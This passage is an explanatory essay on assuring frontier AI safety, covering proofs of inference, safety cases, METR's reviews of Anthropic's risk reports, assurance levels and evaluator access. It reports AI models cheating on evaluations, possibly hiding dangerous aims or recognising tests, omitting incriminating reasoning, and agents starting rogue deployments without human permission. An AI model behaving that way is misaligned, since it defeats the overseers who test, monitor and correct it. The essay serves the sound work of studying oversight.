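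Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them. The program that produces the proofs has no formal verification. A bug in it should not make a careful checker accept a false proof, but it might leak information about the weights. Customers therefore have the most reason to worry about the checking program, and the company about the proving program.

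### A score of 87%

Suppose a company publishes a signed statement that the model with fingerprint H scored 87% on benchmark B, which has 1,000 questions. If each question and answer fits into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove all the answers in under three hours on one GPU. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and an outsider could check them in under five hours.

| What a reader might conclude | Proved? | How it could be false |
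|---|---|---|
| H's answers scored 87% on B under the agreed scoring code | Yes | The chip, the cryptography or the checking software failed |
| H is the model that customers use | No | The company serves a cheaper model |
| H did not see B in training | No | The questions leaked a year earlier |
| B measures how dangerous a model is | No | The dangerous abilities are ones B doesn't test |
| The company has no other model | No | A stronger one is running internally |

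The company can address the second row by proving every reply or only those that customers challenge. But any further training produces a new fingerprint, even if the model's behaviour barely changes. When METR published observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, fingerprints could have shown whether the released model was identical to that snapshot, but not how much it had changed. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the classifiers and other software around the model unless the company includes them in the proof.

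Contamination is easier to rule out if the company commits to the model before the assessor writes the questions. If the company publishes the commitment H on 1 March and the assessor writes new questions in April, the model can't have learned the answers in training. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the company doesn't see the questions during the test, so the assessor can use them again for the next model.

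Even a company with nothing dangerous to hide can make its model look better than it is by testing several models and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model, each with an independent 85% chance of answering any question correctly. A single version has about a 4% chance of scoring 87% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is over 50%. The company could publish a valid proof for the highest-scoring version without disclosing the other 19 results. The assessor can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and publishing every run in the log.

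A cryptographic proof cannot establish whether benchmark B measures danger. It can even mislead readers, who may transfer their confidence in the cryptography to the benchmark.

### The comparison with proof of reserves

A proof of reserves shows that an exchange can spend certain coins, and a proof of inference shows that a company can run a certain model. Each is stronger evidence of that narrow fact than an accountant's opinion or a manager's signature. But an exchange can borrow coins for the snapshot, and an AI company can test a well-behaved model that it never intends to release. South and colleagues note that a benchmark proof alone lets the public verify that such a model *exists*.

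Both proofs also require trusting the company to include everything relevant. The exchange's proof covers the accounts it put in the tree and omits its other debts. The AI company's proof covers only the models, tests and replies it chose to include.

The parallel fails when outsiders look for omissions. In the earlier example, Chloe could discover that the exchange had left her out because she knew it owed her 8 coins. A model has no customer entries to check. A customer can instead demand a proof for their own reply, which would show whether a different model wrote it. But unlike Chloe, who knew her balance, a customer usually doesn't know what a sound model would have replied. If H has a hidden flaw, the proof will only confirm that the flawed reply came from H.

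A secret internal model is even harder to find. It has no customers, so nobody outside the company holds a record that could contradict the company's, and no public blockchain lists the models a company has trained. Random challenges don't help, however many people make them, because they only test replies from the public service.

Finding omitted models therefore requires access to the company. Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out serious deception, and judged in January 2026 that the top two were not yet feasible. As with unrecorded debts, an assessor could start from outside evidence, such as the chip manufacturer's sales records. One use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is to let regulators check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. If a company owned 100,000 chips and could account for 70,000 this way, inspectors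 would know to ask what the other 30,000 were doing.

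## How much assurance a safety case can carry

Test results, logs and cryptographic proofs each establish something narrow, so someone has to argue from them to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to use. A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It includes the evidence and an explanation of how the evidence supports that claim. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Engineers also write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and AI companies have begun to write similar documents about their models.

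### A tree of claims

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to draft the letters that patients take home, with a doctor checking each draft. Its safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: using the model will not increase the harm patients suffer from medication errors.
  - Claim A: at most 2% of the model's drafts contain a dangerous error. The evidence is a test on 1,000 old cases.
  - Claim B: doctors catch at least 90% of these errors. The evidence is a trial in which the hospital planted errors in drafts.
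  - Claim C: 0.5% of the letters that doctors write alone contain a dangerous error. The evidence is a review of old letters.
- Argument: if A and B are true, at most 0.2% of letters will go out with a dangerous error (2% × 10%), which is less than 0.5%.

Real safety cases have more layers. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment. Claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four subclaims, which concern earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests.

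An assessor could vouch for a safety case's evidence, its argument or its conclusion, and these are very different jobs. Checking the hospital's evidence is ordinary assurance work, in which the assessor confirms that the tests took place and produced the reported numbers.

Checking the argument means asking whether the main claim would follow if A, B and C were all true. Here it would not, because the doctors in the trial were new to the tool and probably knew they were being studied. After six months with a model that is right 98% of the time, they might just skim the drafts. If they caught only 70% of the errors, 0.6% of letters would go out with a dangerous error, even though all the hospital's evidence was genuine.

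The conclusion could still be true if, for example, the model's mistakes are so crude that pharmacists catch nearly all of them before anyone takes the wrong drug. An assessor who knew this could agree with the hospital's main claim while rejecting its argument. But the hospital would be relying on its pharmacists without having written that down, and might later cut their hours.

### How confidence shrinks

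An argument that needs all its premises to be true gets weaker with each one, as the customer's conclusion about the hacking test did. If the errors are independent, the confidence figures multiply:

| Confidence in each premise | Five premises | Ten premises |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

To be 95% confident in an argument with ten premises, an assessor would need to be about 99.5% confident in each premise, and few claims about how an AI model will behave warrant that much confidence.

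In practice the errors are rarely independent, and how much this matters depends on the structure of the argument. If the five premises at 95% are either all true or all false, the argument is 95% likely to hold, compared with 77% if they are independent. If no two are ever false together, it is 75% likely to hold. A shared cause of error therefore makes an argument that needs every premise slightly more likely to hold than multiplying the probabilities implies.

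Shared causes of failure matter far more when a company relies on several checks to back each other up. Suppose three tests would each miss a hidden aim 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each test's misses happen because the model recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises all the tests whenever it recognises one, then all three will miss the aim about 10% of the time. Adding a fourth test of the same kind would barely help.

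Anthropic's Claim 3 combines subclaims rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which together are meant to support a rating of "very unlikely". This is legitimate if the four lines of evidence could fail separately. However, a model that was good at hiding its aims could undermine both the alignment tests and the reassuring record of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often.

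Unwritten premises are even harder to assess. The hospital never stated that doctors would keep reading carefully, so it had no reason to test this. One remedy is to add a premise that nothing important is missing. If the assessor is 80% sure of that, and the five listed premises give 77%, overall confidence falls to 62%. Anthropic's Claim 7, "threat modeling is sufficient", is such a premise. An assessor can't test it directly but can look for counterexamples and count the omissions earlier reviewers found.

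None of these percentages is the chance that the system is safe. If *s* is the chance that the argument is sound, and *t* is the chance that the conclusion is true even if the argument is not, then:

**confidence in the conclusion = s + (1 − s) × t**

If *s* is 77% and *t* is 90%, the answer is about 98%. Most systems do not cause a disaster in any given year, so *t* is often high, and a reviewer can be almost sure of a conclusion even when the argument for it is mediocre.

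The same reasoning is much less reassuring when the claim is that a risk is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) explains why. Suppose a company calculates that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is flawed and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in 20,000, which is 50 times the company's figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a flaw. The company would need to make the argument more reliable or find a separate argument for the same conclusion, because a more precise calculation would not help.

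### Methods for assessing confidence

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that no single number can capture how much confidence a safety case deserves. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the assessor examines the case in three ways. The first is to ask whether the argument would be logically sound if the evidence supported the claims it is meant to support, and whether each piece of evidence is weighty enough. The assessor can use probabilities in this step.

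The assessor then looks for *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim might be false or an inference might fail. One defeater for the hospital's argument is that doctors will start to skim, which the hospital could answer by planting errors again after six months. Whoever writes the case should record each defeater and how they dealt with it, so that a reviewer doesn't have to start again.

Some doubts will remain, and the assessor has to judge whether they are acceptable. For example, the hospital may not be able to find out how the model would perform during an epidemic of a new disease. Bloomfield and Rushby want someone to accept that risk consciously and in writing.

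Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), using an argument that a model cannot give attackers much help with hacking. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though trying helped them improve the safety case. To make the numbers more reproducible, they proposed having several language models estimate the probability of each basic claim, read one another's reasoning, and revise their answers, as human experts do in a Delphi exercise.

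Reproducible numbers help a reviewer decide which claims to examine first, but they shouldn't persuade anyone that a case is sound. Language models learn from much the same text, so ten of them could agree because they all miss the same problem, and the formula would then turn their agreement into a precise but badly wrong number.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct.

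BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a project team in the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" while giving its client the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ had supported the result without reading BAE Systems' reports.

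Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this will treat a safety case as paperwork and an unresolved hazard as an incomplete form. The flying record was real evidence, but it was weaker than it looked. The air force only added the refuelling equipment in the 1980s, so the aircraft had flown for less than 30 years in the form that caught fire.

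Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, though his review is often used as an argument against them. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind people what they were supposed to look for, and keeping them short enough to read.

The title of Anthropic's *Risk Report* fits his advice, but all eight of the report's main claims about misalignment are reassuring, such as that a danger is unlikely or that the company would probably contain it. The risk of writing to confirm a belief therefore remains, and the reviewer matters a great deal.

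### METR's five reviews

METR has reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk, and each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to a checklist, interview with one employee | Agreed |
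| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, but uncertain about one of four key claims |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | The report and other non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Agreed as a best guess |
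| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

("Sabotage" here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.)

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run that relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR fully agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

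METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises the possibility that a model might not need to write down a plan to hide its goals, because training could have taught it to hide them by habit. It might similarly recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR still considered this unlikely and not a significant sabotage risk, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

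METR also tested some of the premises. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to see whether their answers matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4.

By March 2026 the argument had changed. Anthropic's Claim 2 was that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. Claim 3 was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts Claim 2 but marks Claim 3 "Uncertain", meaning METR was not sure the assessment would have found dangerous goals if the model had them.

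METR's two main reasons were that models can probably tell that many of the test scenarios are artificial, and that METR knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, for example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

METR also objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff believed the model could soon do this work with better tools. But five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. The five may simply have misunderstood the question, but an assessor would still want to know whether Anthropic had questioned the people who said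 no as closely as those who said yes.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave openly and often, but little evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity. It also couldn't have been part of the original argument for releasing the model, because it didn't exist until after the release.

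The May 2026 review distinguishes most clearly between the argument and the conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. The staff survey's questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously before automating all of it.

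METR then agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In the formula's terms, METR gave the argument a low *s* and the conclusion a high *t*. The review therefore counts against Anthropic's reasoning, although it supports the conclusion.

### Low risk for a different reason

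The review of 20 October 2026 by Jurkovic and colleagues concerned the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls Model 2. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They read the internal version of the report but did not examine the data behind it, so they could not vouch for the evidence. They also did not vouch for the argument, because they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, although their best guess about the conclusion matched Anthropic's.

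That guess rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, which matters as soon as anyone asks about the next model. Suppose, to simplify, that a model causes a catastrophe only if it has dangerous aims, is able to carry them out, and gets past the company's safeguards. In this invented example, two reviewers both put the overall risk at 0.05%:

| | Has dangerous aims | Able to carry them out | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk if ability rises to 90% |
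|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who trusts alignment and safeguards | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Reviewer who trusts only the model's limits | 20% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05% | 9% |

The two reviewers would endorse the same statement today but disagree by a factor of 100 about a more capable model. METR's position is closer to the second reviewer's, although METR gave no such numbers. Its agreement therefore applies only for a short time. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared.

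Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods in the report would detect a higher risk. This may be their most serious criticism, because a "low" rating is weak evidence if the methods could miss a higher risk, just as a clean report is weak evidence if the assessor often misses problems.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have seen an argument that looked somewhat stronger than the one METR read.

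A reviewer who thinks a risk is low should be free to say so, and if METR had withheld its agreement, readers would have been misled into thinking it saw more risk than it did. METR had also spent years measuring what models can do, so its judgement about their limits was worth more than a guess from someone who had only read the report. But this was METR's own judgement, and an accountant who rejected a company's calculations would not sign the accounts because the total seemed about right.

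METR had much better access for the November review and saw extensive internal data. It carried out the review alongside a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The additional information did not simply reassure METR, which had doubts about whether the July models were still below the early-warning threshold. A reader who had concluded that the risk was low because the models were below the threshold would need another reason to keep that conclusion.

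Anthropic's redactions to the separate assessment make METR's reasons harder for outsiders to weigh this time. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

Five agreements in a row are much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, because METR wrote all five reviews, two of them concerned Opus 4.6, and two covered the same August report. If METR is wrong about how to measure a model's limits, it could be wrong in every review. The reviews also don't form a clear trend, because the claims, models and access all changed.

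### The case for safety cases

The best reason to write premises down is that other people can then find false ones. During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning traces, which could teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

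Anthropic had apparently been wrong about an aspect of its own training that affected how far anyone could trust its monitoring. A general statement that the model was safe would have given METR no reason to ask. The correction came from the company's own staff, who already had the data but had not looked at it closely enough.

A written case also lets reviewers notice what a later version omits. In the 2025 report, one condition for applying the conclusion to later models was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out in February 2026. METR noticed because it had the earlier list to compare, and argued that without the condition, the case against one of the eight routes to catastrophe, sabotage inside another AI company, would be substantially weaker.

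Conditions like these limit how long a safety case remains valid, which most evaluation reports don't do. If a large developer starts to use Claude widely, everyone can see which part of the argument needs to be reviewed.

### The case against

The company that writes a safety case chooses the claims, decides what counts as evidence for them, and usually begins writing when it already hopes to release the product. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

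Review does not fully solve this, because the company can revise its case to satisfy the reviewer. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. In 2026, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6. Some of this was real progress, as when Anthropic supplied information it had left out, but the model itself was the same before and after the revision. An issue can be resolved by new evidence or by better phrasing, so it helps to check which. METR made this easier in 2026 by publishing its reviews of both versions and recommending its review of the original.

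A polished safety case can also be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. Without one, the Nimrod's project team would at least have known that nobody had analysed the aircraft's hazards.

On balance, companies should keep writing safety cases, because the two best discoveries in METR's reviews, the mistaken answer about training and the missing condition, both depended on having specific premises to examine. Safety cases are much better for finding errors than for certifying that a model is safe. Whoever commissions a review should ask for separate findings on the evidence, the argument and the conclusion, and for a statement of which parts of the reviewer's agreement rest on evidence from outside the case. They could also pay a second team to argue that the model is not safe enough, with the same access and the same deadline. If that team makes a serious effort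 and finds little to write, that is better evidence of safety than another 50 pages from the company.

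## Access, independence and the right to publish

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report sixteen days apart. The first team read one document, while the second had eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The second team could conclude more, mainly because it had more access rather than more skill. Readers can learn from a review only what the company lets the assessors see and publish.

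### How the terms limit a report

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 companies had a serious problem, and the assessor found 90% of the problems within scope. With full access, 2.4% of the clean reports were wrong. With half the problems out of scope, 12% were wrong. Even a perfect assessor would reduce that only to 11%, because 100 of the problems are in areas nobody examined.

Publication terms also matter, because a company's right to veto its own report can hide failures without making the published reports less reliable. Suppose an assessor with full access finds problems at 180 companies, and all 180 veto their reports. Readers then see 820 clean reports, of which still only 2.4% are wrong.

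Now suppose that companies have no veto but can secretly delete findings, and half of the 180 do. Of the 910 reports that then look clean, 110, or 12%, come from companies with a serious problem. Secret redactions can therefore mislead readers of a published report more than a veto would. An assessor who is allowed to disclose that something important is missing can prevent most of this.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

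Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels to show how much access, time and checking support a conclusion. They worry that a narrow audit can be correct and still mislead people about the company. The assessor might examine only the company's best-behaved models, or the company might change the filters or tools around a model after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined, and a company with a secure public product may leave its model weights easy to steal. At higher levels, the assessor can rule out more of these problems and, eventually, deliberate deception.

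| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Several versions of a model, its reasoning traces, and safety filters on or off | Partial view of the models' internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records | Everything about all models, including training data and detailed logs | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
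| Access to the company | Written representations, organisation chart, some key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee, plus internal messages about safety | Full access for several separately chosen teams, with short-notice inspections |
| Main methods | Run private tests for dangerous abilities and limited attacks on safeguards | Repeat some of the company's tests, attack safeguards extensively, look for sandbagging, check that the tested model is the deployed one | Monitor models and computing continuously, review major decisions as they happen | Verify hardware, take sample chips apart, attack the verification system itself, pay whistleblowers |
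| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The assessor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, practice that differs from the documents, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised chips | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
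| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. They give one figure for the top two levels together, and it is probably too low for AAL-4, where several teams would inspect the company all the time.

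The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the people who wrote the proposal worked at METR. The proposal acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit in some other fields. It includes this level because the work gives readers better evidence than a company's assessment of itself, which is a good reason to do the work but a weak one for calling it an audit.

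### The comparison with accountants' levels

AAL-1 is called limited assurance, like the accountants' version, and leads to a similar kind of conclusion, in which the assessor reports finding no evidence of a problem. But accountants cannot give limited assurance just by asking questions, whereas an AAL-1 assessor accepts most of the company's representations without verifying them. An AAL-1 report may therefore provide weaker evidence about the company's behavior than an accountant's review does, but stronger evidence about what its model can do, because the assessor tests the model directly.

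AAL-2 is harder to match to a level of financial assurance. Some American standards use its label, "moderate assurance", for a review, but the work is closer to an examination because the assessor relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves and repeats some of the company's tests. AAL-2 differs from reasonable assurance in how it treats fraud. A financial auditor has to look for material errors, accidental or deliberate, while an AAL-2 assessor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only at AAL-3 would the assessor expect to detect most concealment.

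Unlike the accountants' levels, the AI Assurance Levels also rise with how much of the company the assessor examines. An assessor could be nearly certain that a model failed a hacking exercise 60 times and still be at AAL-1, because nobody had examined the company's other models.

Brundage and colleagues want predefined criteria, as accountants do, but acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet. If the criteria are vague, even an AAL-3 audit could reach a conclusion that nobody knows how to interpret. A useful report would give the AAL for the whole engagement and state how confident the assessor is in each claim.

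### What companies have agreed to

The terms of real engagements changed quickly during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

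No company had the right to approve the pilot report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. That freedom does little to weaken what METR wrote about the four participants, but it means readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

METR had less freedom in its review of 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft. The team had started the review under older terms and expected different terms for later work.

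On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

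In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the terms.

| Engagement | Access | Time | Payment to METR | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The four companies' most capable internal models with raw reasoning traces, and other non-public information | Assessment window of four weeks | None | No veto, but a company could leave silently or redact its own non-public information. METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant |
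| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, 20 October 2026 | Internal version of one report | "Relatively lightweight" | None | Anthropic could veto or redact. METR disclosed that there were no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | None, but free tokens | Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose this and state whether its findings depended on it |
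| Anthropic's terms of October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, for six people | Ongoing | None | No veto. Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | An agreed scope for each assessor | Ongoing | None | Assessors publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Companies have good reason to limit access. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an assessor that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target.

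### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

The assessment of 5 November is the clearest example of what deep access can and can't give the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. If AI speeds up AI development, progress could become much faster still, leaving less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

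Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the work. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's description, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

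METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks into one score:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
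| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure doesn't fit the headline well. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

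Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. That argument fails once unreleased internal models are included. No outsider could have established this from public products, however good their tests.

METR also saw evidence that changes how Anthropic's August report reads. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

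The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to 2. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

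Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, so she was in much the same position as any other careful reader. The public index is too imprecise to settle the question, since its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A firmer answer depends on METR's overall judgement, which METR based largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### What the redactions cost readers

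METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic said this was because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same. Many people who worry about AI would not want that.

But it is hard to remove such details without also removing what outsiders need to check the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of various possible bottlenecks. Readers can argue about the index, which describes the past, but they have much less basis for judging whether progress will speed up again next year.

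Investors accept that financial auditors also publish almost none of their evidence, but auditors apply published accounting standards, inspectors may read their files, and investors may sue. METR has no settled standard to apply and no inspector, so readers have more need to see its evidence. In September Cotra argued that outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. The November assessment did not meet Cotra's standard on its most important evidence.

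One remedy is to let an outside party read the full version. METR did this for Anthropic when it read an unredacted risk report and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A government agency or a second assessor could do the same for METR's work. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic. That would bypass the company's control over publication, though a congressional committee would need staff who could understand the assessment.

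### Money and access

METR avoids the most familiar conflict of interest because it is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no pay for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It does accept access and free tokens from AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough for about 70 AAL-2 engagements at Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate. If an AI company stops cooperating, METR can afford the loss, but it can't buy that company's internal data.

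In the pilot report, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced the offer of a silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but METR might have applied a lower standard to flattering claims, and readers can't check whether it did.

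Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections already familiar in financial auditing. An auditor's payment should not depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and people who move between AI companies and audit firms should wait before working on audits of their former employers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is often treated as a threat to the firm's independence, but they think a higher limit may be necessary for AI because there are so few clients. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to stop companies paying their own auditors.

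All of these deal with money or personal ties, so they would do little for an assessor that takes no money but needs the company's permission to return. Standard contracts would help more. If every leading company had to offer the same access and publication rights, an assessor could write a harsh report without fearing worse terms next time. Brundage and colleagues also favour standard terms, partly to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor.

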